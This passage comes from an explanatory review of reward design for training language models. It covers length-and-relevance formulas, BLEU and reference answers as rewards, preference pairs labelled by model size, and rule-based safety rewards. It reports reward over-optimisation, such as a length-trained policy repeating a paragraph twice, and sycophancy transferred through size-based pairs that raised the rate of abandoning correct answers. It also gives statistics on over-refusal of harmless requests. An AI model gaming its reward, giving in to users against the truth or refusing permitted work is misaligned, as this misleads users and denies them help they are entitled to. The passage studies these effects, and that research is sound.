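The function $F$ rescales similarities to the range of the length incentive, which keeps training stable. If similarities run from 0.2 to 1 and the length incentive runs from 0 to 4, then $F(a) = 5(a-0.2)$. A short answer with a similarity of 0.9 and no repetition gets a reward of 3.5, while a rambling one with a similarity of 0.5 and a repetition score of 0.6 gets 0.9.

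One of the paper's sample prompts asks for three antonyms of the odd word "laureating". The policy trained without the branch listed at least seven words, including "honoring" and "praising", which are closer to synonyms. The policy trained with the branch gave three words, "denigrating", "disparaging" and "belittling".

### How well the gold score followed

Kim and Seo measured success by the rank correlation between the two scores across the checkpoints of a run. This correlation is 1 if both scores rank the checkpoints in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

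| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Complete formula | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When length was the only reward, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run. Adding the repetition penalty made the fall much smaller, and adding relevance as well removed most of what remained. Relevance alone failed much as length alone did, which is unsurprising because a policy could presumably raise its average relevance by echoing the question.

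These correlations are less impressive than they sound. A run of 5,000 steps has only about eleven checkpoints, so a correlation of 0.99 means that one pair of neighbouring checkpoints is out of order. PPO also pushes the formula's own score up through most of the run, so the correlation mainly reflects whether the gold score rose too. It doesn't measure how far the gold score rose, and the complete formula started more slowly than the others. It also doesn't show that the formula and the gold model would rank two answers to the same prompt the same way.

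The increase from 0.86 to 0.99 is especially weak evidence for the branch, because the ordinary (Pearson) correlation on Anthropic-HH fell slightly, from 0.96 without the branch to 0.92 with it. The gold scores of the final policies are better evidence. On closed-ended prompts, the policy trained without the branch scored clearly lower.

Kim and Seo also tried the complete formula on two stronger starting models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and doubled the run to 10,000 steps. The gold score still rose, but it levelled off after about 5,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger one, and then fluctuated. AlpacaEval win rates went up by 5 to 6 points. So the formula seems to delay and reduce over-optimisation, but it helps less when the starting model is already good.

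### Why length alone failed this time

Kim and Seo think the 2023 runs were too short to show the decline. Singhal and colleagues usually trained for 150 to 200 steps and never for more than 400, while the gold score here kept rising until at least step 1,000.

But a step isn't the same amount of training in both studies. Singhal and colleagues used batches of 64 answers, so 400 steps is about 25,600 answers. Judging by the settings Kim and Seo list, their batches held between 8 and 32 answers, which would put the peak of the gold score between 8,000 and 48,000 answers. The longest 2023 runs may therefore have approached or even passed the peak, and run length alone might not explain the difference.

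The target length probably matters as much. The 2023 reward stopped rising once a response reached the target, but the length incentive keeps rising as responses get longer. On Anthropic-HH, the policy trained on the length incentive wrote 351 tokens on average, up from 126 for the SFT model, and its score for repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.05 to 0.32. When asked why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving, it gave the same two-sentence paragraph twice.

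Kim and Seo's policy produced repetitive text even though they used a KL penalty. This qualifies Singhal and colleagues' suspicion that the penalty prevents such repetition when the reward is based on length. The penalty may be enough when the policy only has to reach a moderate target, but not when every additional word increases the reward.

Part of the disagreement also comes from how quality was measured. The 2023 study used AI judges to choose between answers, and by that measure length alone still looks like an improvement in 2024. GPT-4 chose the length-trained policy's answers over the SFT model's in 67.5% of comparisons on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions, even though the policy's gold score had fallen far below its peak.

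### How good were the policies?

The next table gives results for Anthropic-HH, with GPT-4 as the judge. The Vicuna-Bench column shows the win rate against the SFT model, the AlpacaEval column shows the win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the MT-Bench column shows a score out of 10. UltraRM-13B is another leading open reward model of the time. The last column shows the average length of the AlpacaEval answers in tokens.

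| Trained on | Vicuna-Bench | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (SFT model) | 50.0% | 15.9% | 3.9 | 126 |
| Length | 67.5% | 16.9% | 3.4 | 351 |
| Length × repetition | 71.9% | 20.3% | 3.9 | 285 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 71.9% | 23.2% | 4.0 | 305 |
| Complete formula | 76.9% | 23.4% | 4.4 | 243 |
| UltraRM-13B | 73.8% | 28.0% | 4.2 | 213 |
| StarlingRM-34B (gold) | 79.4% | 29.1% | 4.3 | 220 |

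Kim and Seo point out that the formula beat UltraRM-13B on Vicuna-Bench and MT-Bench. But the 3-point gap on Vicuna-Bench is only two or three questions out of 80. On AlpacaEval, which has ten times as many prompts, UltraRM-13B was ahead by 4.6 points, which is probably a real difference. The formula beat two weaker learned reward models on AlpacaEval, SteamSHP-XL (19.6%) and OpenAssistant's (19.1%). Its gain was a bit over half of the gold model's, 7.5 points compared with 13.2.

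The formula's answers broadly resemble those of the policy trained on the gold model. They are only slightly longer, they repeat themselves about as little (0.09 against 0.08), and GPT-4 judged about the same share of their sentences relevant to the question (85.1% against 85.3%). The branch brought the length down, whereas adding relevance raised the average from 285 tokens to 305, as one would expect if length times relevance measures total on-topic text.

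On AlpacaFarm the ingredients contributed differently. The table also includes results on SuperNI, a set of 119 language tasks the models had not trained on. Its score, ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with a reference answer. Researchers use tests like this to look for an "alignment tax", the loss of other skills when a model trains on preferences.

| Trained on | AlpacaEval | Relevant sentences | SuperNI |
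|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (SFT model) | 23.2% | 88.2% | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1% | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Length × repetition | 41.6% | 81.3% | 13.1 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 41.5% | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Complete formula | 37.2% | 86.4% | 34.9 |
| Complete formula, random prompt labels | 34.8% | 82.6% | 28.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1% | 85.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B (gold) | 44.0% | 87.3% | 17.3 |

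Length and the repetition penalty were enough, or nearly enough, for a high win rate. Adding relevance did not raise it, and adding the branch lowered it by about 4 points. The branch's benefit appears in the last column, where the complete formula kept all of the SFT model's score while the gold model lost half of it.

So the complete formula is not a faithful copy of the gold model. A faithful copy would also have lowered SuperNI performance, and in that respect the version without the branch is the better imitation. It is reasonable to consider the complete formula the better reward for this reason, but that advantage doesn't come from tracking the gold model. The size of the alignment tax is also uncertain, because many SuperNI tasks call for only a few words, and a long answer that contains the right words still gets a low ROUGE-L score. Some of the loss may therefore be a change of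 format rather than a lost skill.

The run with random labels separates two things that the branch does. It rewards similarity to reference answers on some of the prompts, and it uses GPT-4's judgement to pick which ones. Going from no branch to a random branch raised SuperNI from 22.6 to 28.4, and using GPT-4's labels raised it again to 34.9. About half of the improvement therefore came from having reference answers in the reward at all, wherever they happened to fall. (These are single runs, so the split is rough.)

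### A poor judge that trains a good policy

The formula's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench is poor, as these percentages show.

| Scorer | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 77.7 | 32.0 | 41.5 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
| Length × repetition × relevance | 83.5 | 32.5 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
| Complete formula | 80.2 | 46.3 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 97.2 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 70.6 |
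| StarlingRM-34B (gold) | 97.5 | 55.7 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 85.1 |

The complete formula has an accuracy of 59.5%, against 85.1% for the gold model. The version without the branch is less accurate than chance, yet on AlpacaFarm a policy trained with it won 41.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 34.1% for UltraRM-13B.

Looking at the categories separately resolves much of the puzzle. The judges of the trained policies mostly compared everyday helpful answers. The closest category is Chat, where every version of the formula is right about 80% of the time. The low overall figures come from the other categories. In Safety, the better answer is often a brief refusal, which a length reward scores low. In Reasoning, a wrong solution can be just as long and relevant as a correct one. A formula that can't distinguish correct from incorrect mathematics may do little harm if hardly any of the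 test prompts depend on mathematical correctness.

That explanation covers only part of the gap, because even on Chat the formula has an error rate of 19.8%, against 2.5% for the gold model. Kim and Seo suggest that the KL penalty may play a role, since it ties the policy to an imperfect SFT model. The mismatch also occurs with other reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that a reward model's score on existing benchmarks correlates only weakly with the quality of the policy trained with it.

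The branch raised the Safety score by 21 points and the Chat-Hard and Reasoning scores by 14 or 15 each, while the Chat score fell slightly.

### What the formula knows

The complete formula replaced a 34-billion-parameter reward model with a few lines of arithmetic, but three of its inputs are not simple. GPT-4 sorted the prompts, a person or a model had to write the reference answers, and Contriever learned its embeddings from a large body of text.

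GPT-4's sorting is rough. Kim and Seo checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with about 83%. GPT-4 labeled "How do you heal cuticles?" closed-ended and "How can I deodorize clothes without washing them?" open-ended, and it's hard to see why. Still, the random-label run shows that the labels carry useful information.

The formula needs no preference pairs, but preference data also entered training on Anthropic-HH through the SFT model, which had learned to imitate the 161,000 answers that people preferred in that dataset. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a model that already reflected those choices, and the KL penalty kept the trained model close to that starting point.

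Contriever adds less than the word "relevance" suggests. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested several retrievers on 250 factual questions, using pairs of passages that differed in one sentence. That sentence contained the answer in one passage and only named the subject of the question in the other. The plain version of Contriever, which Kim and Seo used, tended to score the passage without the answer higher. A harder test paired a passage that had the answer buried in unrelated text with a short one that just repeated the subject's name. Contriever scored the passage with the answer higher in one of the 250 pairs (0.4%).

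So query relevance is better understood as a check that the answer stays on topic. That may be enough for the formula, since the problem it had to fix was answers drifting off topic. Fayyaz and colleagues also found that retrievers give lower scores to longer texts, because unrelated material dilutes the average, and higher scores to texts that repeat the subject's name. The lower scores for longer texts help restrain the length incentive, but a model could still raise its score by repeating the name. The repetition penalty only partly prevents this, because a name can recur in many different trigrams.

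Contriever may also add a little factual knowledge. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) gave eight retrievers pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer they named. The more probable one answer was under the underlying language model, the more the retriever's score shifted towards the sentence containing it. The effect was real but weak for Contriever, with a correlation of 0.29. It could move a policy slightly towards answers that were common in Contriever's training text, which are often correct. But the complete formula uses query relevance only for open-ended prompts, which usually have no single correct answer for the bias to favour.

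None of this amounts to a check on truth. One sample answer from the policy trained on the complete formula explains that turkeys "are believed to have migrated to the New World in great numbers". Turkeys are native to the Americas. (Learned reward models have their own lapses. The policy trained on UltraRM-13B advised a language learner to use the "Method of Feigned Passivity", which involves pretending to forget vocabulary.)

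### How far the result reaches

The gold model was trained on Nectar, a dataset of AI judgements, and GPT-4 judged the finished policies. The formula therefore came close to matching AI judges' preferences, and Kim and Seo acknowledge that there is no guarantee their gold model reflects human ones. Some of the formula's success may come from the AI judges' shared bias towards length.

Kim and Seo also chose the ingredients by watching the gold score on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, then used the same prompts for their largest comparison of win rates. They tried only a handful of formulas, so they can't have fitted the prompts very closely, but they did use the gold model to guide the design. Someone without a strong reward model to check against might not have arrived at this formula.

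They limit their claims to general helpfulness and say that results for reasoning, coding or harmlessness might have been entirely different. The RewardBench figures for Safety and Reasoning suggest that they would have been.

The length term is probably weaker now too. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tend to score correct answers lower for being verbose. With a gold model like these, optimising a reward that grows with every on-topic word would presumably lead to over-optimisation sooner.

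Later work has mostly developed the other half of the formula, similarity to a reference answer. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) used this similarity as the reward for every prompt, with no length incentive. It compared the embeddings of the policy's answer and a human-written one, and subtracted a point for long repeated passages, though training stayed stable even without that penalty. Starting from the base model Qwen-7B, this method gave a win rate of 26.3% on AlpacaEval, against 21.0% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. Using both methods in sequence gave 30.7%.

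Wang and colleagues compared their reward with supervised fine-tuning, not a learned reward model, so their result doesn't show that it matches one. The result does fit the SuperNI finding that rewarding similarity to a reference protects other skills. Supervised fine-tuning on one of their two datasets lowered Llama-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 33.0 to 23.1. Training on similarity left it at 32.7.

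Two further methods change where the reference comes from or how similarity becomes reward. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) takes the reference from a stronger "parent" model, so nobody has to write one. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives zero reward when the similarity $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, and $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ when it is above. With $\tau = 0.6$, a similarity of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5. The threshold is the level the model already reaches after initial fine-tuning, so the policy gets a reward only when it exceeds that level.

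Choosing the type of reward to suit the prompt has meanwhile become common practice. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general training stage with three sources of reward: rules where a rule can check the output, an AI judge with a reference answer where one exists, and a reward model trained on human preferences for the rest. The reward model thus covers the kind of open-ended prompt for which Kim and Seo had used length, repetition and relevance.

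## Can overlap with a reference answer stand in for a reward model?

Kim and Seo used a trained network to compare answers with a reference. An older and simpler method is to count the words and phrases that the two texts share. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models with such a count, BLEU, as the only reward. Researchers devised BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translations, and many later researchers considered it too crude for open-ended text.

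### How BLEU works

BLEU takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the answer and works out what share of each also appears in the reference. A run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word gains nothing. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the four shares, $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ the length of the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

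BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, an answer consisting of only four consecutive words from the reference could get a perfect score of 1.

Suppose the reference is "Blot the stain and rinse it with cold water".

| Answer | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot the stain and rinse with cold water | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Blot the stain and rinse it with hot water | 8/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 1 | 0.75 |
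| Dab it dry and run it under the cold tap | 4/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 1 | 0 |

The answer that recommends hot water scores higher than a good paraphrase, which scores zero. In practice, Chang and colleagues smooth the formula so that a missing match doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. More references help with paraphrases, because a run of words then counts if it appears in any of them, and the brevity penalty uses whichever reference is closest in length to the answer.

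### Agreement with people's votes

Chang and colleagues tested how often BLEU picks the answer that people prefer. They used about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, leaving out ties and very short or long texts. They had several language models write reference answers to the same prompts.

| Rule for picking the winner | Agreement with the vote |
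|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives different ones in its introduction and its main analysis. With about 900 votes, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly three points, so the gap between BLEU with five references and the reward models could be very small. BLEU with five references beats the length rule by nine points, which is too large a difference to be chance.

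Matching phrases can pick out a better answer. In one example, the prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score shared the figure of 6.1 billion and the language headings with the reference, which Claude wrote. The figure raised the score because it matched the reference, since BLEU doesn't check whether a figure is correct.

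Gemini was one of the strongest models that wrote references, but its references worked worse than Claude's. Gemini's were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this length mismatch and agreement with the votes, and suspect that unmatched phrases obscure the signal.

The brevity penalty may be a simpler explanation. If the reference has 450 words and the two answers have 100 and 120, the penalty multiplies their scores by 0.03 and 0.06. The longer answer then wins unless the shorter one matches more than twice as well, so BLEU comes close to picking the longer answer. With a 160-word reference, the multipliers are 0.55 and 0.72, and matching phrases matter much more.

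Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, gave better agreement than either alone, so their errors must be partly different.

BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning. In a larger sample of about 18,000 comparisons, it came closest to the reward models on writing and code but agreed poorly with people on mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in ways that share no words, such as "one half" and "0.5".

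### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues assembled 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the data behind Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each prompt came with a reference answer; people wrote 45% of these, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The team kept the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, then ran GRPO separately with each of three rewards: BLEU, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and a random number between 0 and 1.

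The table gives the average over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. "Imitation" is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same 5,000 reference answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
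| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own post-trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

On the larger Qwen model, BLEU produced a gain of 10.3 points, against 11.6 for the reward model. On the smaller one, BLEU's gain of 3.7 points was not as close to the reward model's 6.1. The Llama result is less informative because Chang and colleagues had to fine-tune Llama on all 50,000 reference answers before it could handle chat prompts, and every method then added only a few points.

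The random reward is a control for the possibility that GRPO itself produced the gains. Other researchers had found that random rewards can make some Qwen models better at mathematics. Here, the random reward left the larger Qwen model almost unchanged and made the smaller one worse, so the gains didn't come from GRPO itself.

The results of training with BLEU depended heavily on the choice of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 after training on the prompts where its first answers matched the references least, 40.7 after training on a random selection, and 33.4 after training on those where they matched best, which is slightly below its score without training. Selecting prompts by BLEU does not seem to have put the reward model at a disadvantage on the Qwen models, since it did about as well when prompts were selected by its own scores.

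Two of the paper's authors, who had not seen any outputs before, also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced which. One rated the BLEU-trained policy's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases and preferred the reward model's policy in the other 32.5%. For the other, the figures were 52.5% and 47.5%. The two annotators' agreement was only fair. The results are compatible with equal quality, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

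The BLEU-trained policy's answers were somewhat more factual than those of the policy trained with the reward model. Chang and colleagues measured this with VeriScore, which extracts the factual claims from an answer and checks them against web searches. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, searches supported 63.9% of the BLEU-trained policy's claims and 56.0% of the other policy's. The BLEU-trained policy also led by 3.3 and 4.4 points on two sets of longer answers. Training a policy to match references that contain correct facts could plausibly have this effect.

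The checker, VeriScore, is unreliable, though. When asked for the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained policy named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. VeriScore accepted the claim that Tanaka was the world's oldest living person but rejected the claim that she was alive.

### What the reference contributes

BLEU agreed with people less often than the length rule did when the reference came from a tiny model, but it came within a few points of the reward models when the reference came from Claude. The formula contains no information about what makes an answer good, so that information must come from the references.

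The supervised fine-tuning results in the table support the same conclusion. When run for as many steps as GRPO, supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than GRPO with a BLEU reward on the larger Qwen model and nearly four points better on the smaller one. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair. Still, if training a model to copy the references works as well as rewarding it for resembling them, the reward formula probably isn't what made the difference.

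A reference also has to suit the overlap formula. After training on 1,000 prompts with references from Gemini, the larger Qwen model scored 34.6, almost exactly its score before training. With references from Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, it scored 41.9, close to the 42.4 it reached with Claude's references. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while training cut off the policy's answers at 512.

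Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, more cleanly separated the effect of imitating references from the effect of scoring answers by overlap with them. They had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 prompts, which cost about $40, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate them. They then trained the fine-tuned model with DPO, using different scorers to choose the better and worse of its own answers. The scorers included ROUGE, which measures overlap, and BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings.

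| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Learned reward model, no imitation | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Imitation, then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| Imitation, then BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| Imitation, then the model as its own judge | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Same, with the reference in view | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| Imitation, then learned reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |

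Training by imitation alone beat training with the reward model alone. But once the policy had learned what it could by imitation, ROUGE added only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval, while the reward model added 20. The gap was smaller on Arena-Hard, where ROUGE added 9.9 points and the reward model added 16.4. Overlap with a reference therefore looks like a good substitute for a reward model mainly when the policy hasn't already learned from the references another way.

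The references worked best when shown to a language model judge, which can recognise a paraphrase or a wrong number. This judge did as well as the learned reward model. The quality of the references mattered here too, at least on AlpacaEval, where the score fell from 73.1 to 44.4 when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. The score on Arena-Hard hardly changed.

Rewarding overlap can also make a model worse. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) started from versions of Qwen2.5 that were already post-trained. Their references came from Reddit answers, an older OpenAI model and web documents, and many were probably worse than what Qwen could already write. GPT-4 rated the 3-billion-parameter model's answers 3.59 out of 5 before this further training, 3.37 after GRPO with ROUGE as the reward, and 2.59 after plain imitation. With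 the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ROUGE lowered the rating from 3.21 to 2.62.

Li and colleagues got much better results from the same references with PrefBERT, a small network trained on 19,000 rated answers to compare an answer with a reference. It raised the ratings to 3.98 and 3.74. So even poor references can be useful if the scorer has learned which similarities matter. Human raters judged training on overlap less harshly, and rated the larger ROUGE-trained model about the same as the model it started from. GPT-4 had given its highest rating to the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, but the human raters disliked that policy, whose answers averaged 710 words.

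The BLEU result doesn't show that a reward model learns only word overlap, because BLEU measures overlap with a reference answer that already reflects a great deal of judgement. Some of that judgement may come from preference data. Companies had already used such data to train the models that wrote the best references, so a policy that imitates Claude's phrasing learns indirectly from Anthropic's preference data.

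### Are reward models just evaluation metrics?

Researchers designed BLEU to evaluate systems and later used it to train them. Gehrmann argues that this is unsurprising, because evaluation metrics and reward models both score generated text, and both scores should agree with human judgement. They also share faults, such as favouring longer or more confidently worded text. Yet in a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other.

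Two small experiments support the view that reward model researchers have overlooked useful tools. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation pairs of a reward model benchmark. It picked the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It scored 68% on translations into German, one point behind the best large model. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59%, while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77% depending on the source language.

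The other experiment was about whether a summary's content could be traced to the article it summarised. A metric trained on human judgements of such summaries had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, while AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.42 and 0.50.

These experiments show that a scorer built for one narrow task can beat a much larger, more general model at it. But both winners were learned from human ratings, so the results aren't evidence for simple scorers. The trained metric also had an advantage because its data came from the same source as the test.

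Gehrmann nevertheless advises against merging the two fields, because a metric stops being a trustworthy measure of quality once a lab trains on it. The BLEU experiments avoided this problem by using AI judges and people to assess the results.

### Preferring the larger model's answer

Information about which answer is better can come from an even cruder source. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) labeled preference pairs by always preferring the larger model's answer, regardless of what either answer said.

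Geng and colleagues started from the preference data for Tülu 3, for which strong models had answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o had scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts but had Qwen2.5-3B write every preferred answer and Qwen2.5-1.5B every rejected one. DPO on the original data raised the Tülu SFT model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. DPO on the new data instead raised it to 63.4, even though Qwen2.5-3B was roughly as good as the Tülu SFT model itself.

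GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels. When Geng and colleagues replaced the labels with GPT-4o's own choices, the average was 62.9, so careful judgement of each pair did not raise the average.

A toy experiment helps explain how a model can improve by learning from answers no better than its own. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally put 5.9 bold headings in an answer. Imitating answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. The model had learned from the pairs to add more headings, and it went far beyond the number in either answer.

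Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Let $\theta^*$ be the ideal weights, and write the weights of the better and worse teachers as $\alpha_c\theta^* + e_c$ and $\alpha_r\theta^* + e_r$, where $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their errors. Training on the pairs pushes the student along the difference,

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c-e_r)$$

The first part points towards the ideal whenever the supposedly better teacher is in fact better ($\alpha_c > \alpha_r$), even if the student already outperforms both teachers. The second part does harm mainly if it points in the same direction as the student's errors, which is unlikely for random errors in a space with many dimensions.

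Gains were smaller when the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, and levelled off once those answers were as good as the ones from the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred answers affects results most. But training the Tülu model to prefer answers from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model over those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse.

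Real models' errors aren't random, either. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses a feature such as bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, then that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

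When one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 20%, a network can get 80% of the labels right from bullet points alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help.

In Curci and colleagues' experiments, this gave worse results. Preference data from many models with an AI judge improved OLMo2-1B by 4.8 points on average, while data from single pairs of models left it 0.1 points worse. Drawing answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained. These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' success on Tülu and a larger OLMo model. The rule may be less dependable for the smaller and older models that Curci and colleagues mostly used.

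*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model in the same series, combined preference pairs labeled by model size with pairs judged by GPT, and found that the two kinds brought complementary gains.

The size-based pairs also unintentionally taught that model to abandon correct answers more often when the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it. The figure was 35% after training on only the size-based pairs, and 0.6% after training on the same pairs with reversed labels.

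Very few of the pairs involve a user who objects, and Blank and colleagues found none in which the preferred answer wrongly gives in to the user. But Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, and Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

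## How far can written rules replace preference labels?

Reference answers and size-based pairs both pass on traits that nobody chose, such as Qwen3-32B's tendency to give in when a user objects. A more direct method is to write down what a good answer should do and have a language model check each point. The designers then decide what counts as better, and they rely less on preference labels or don't use them at all.

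### Turning a refusal policy into a score

OpenAI tried using written rules in place of preference labels for safety training. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who ranked answers to messages about self-harm and favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. Fixing a mistake like this often means collecting new labels.

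They therefore began with a written policy that assigns each request one of three responses. Someone who asks for malware should get a "hard refusal", a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who talks about suicide should get a "soft refusal", which declines to discuss methods but acknowledges how they feel. The model should comply with everything else, including harmless requests that touch on a dangerous subject, such as classifying a hateful sentence.

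Mu and colleagues then broke the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "it apologises briefly", "it refuses", "it is judgmental towards the user" and "it complies with at least part of the request". Another language model, the grader, reads the prompt and the answer and outputs "yes" or "no" for each proposition. The reward uses the grader's probability of "yes". Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers by hand to refine the grader's instructions.

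These probabilities go into a weighted sum, together with a few summary features such as the probability that the answer is ideal overall. There are between 18 and 23 features $\phi_i$, depending on the kind of response. Training adds the sum to the score of an ordinary reward model, which had learned from human comparisons of helpfulness alone:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

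To fit the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each prompt to order. For a hard refusal, one was ideal, two had flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one did what the user asked. The policy fixes their ranking, so nobody has to compare them. The loss for each pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

which reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point.

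Here is an invented example for a request to write malware, with weights of 2 for refusing, −1.5 for being judgmental and −3 for complying.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.10 |
| "I can't help, and you should be ashamed of asking." | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
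| Working code | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −1.40 |

The working code scores highest by a wide margin on helpfulness alone. The three weights rank the answers correctly, with gaps of more than 1 point, so the loss is zero.

### The comparison with human labels

For the baseline, annotators rated four answers to each of the same safety prompts on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings were added to the reward model's training data. Mu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and themselves judged the answers, without knowing which policy had produced each one.

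| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a low value for either one lowers it. The policy trained on human labels refused 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the policy trained on rules.

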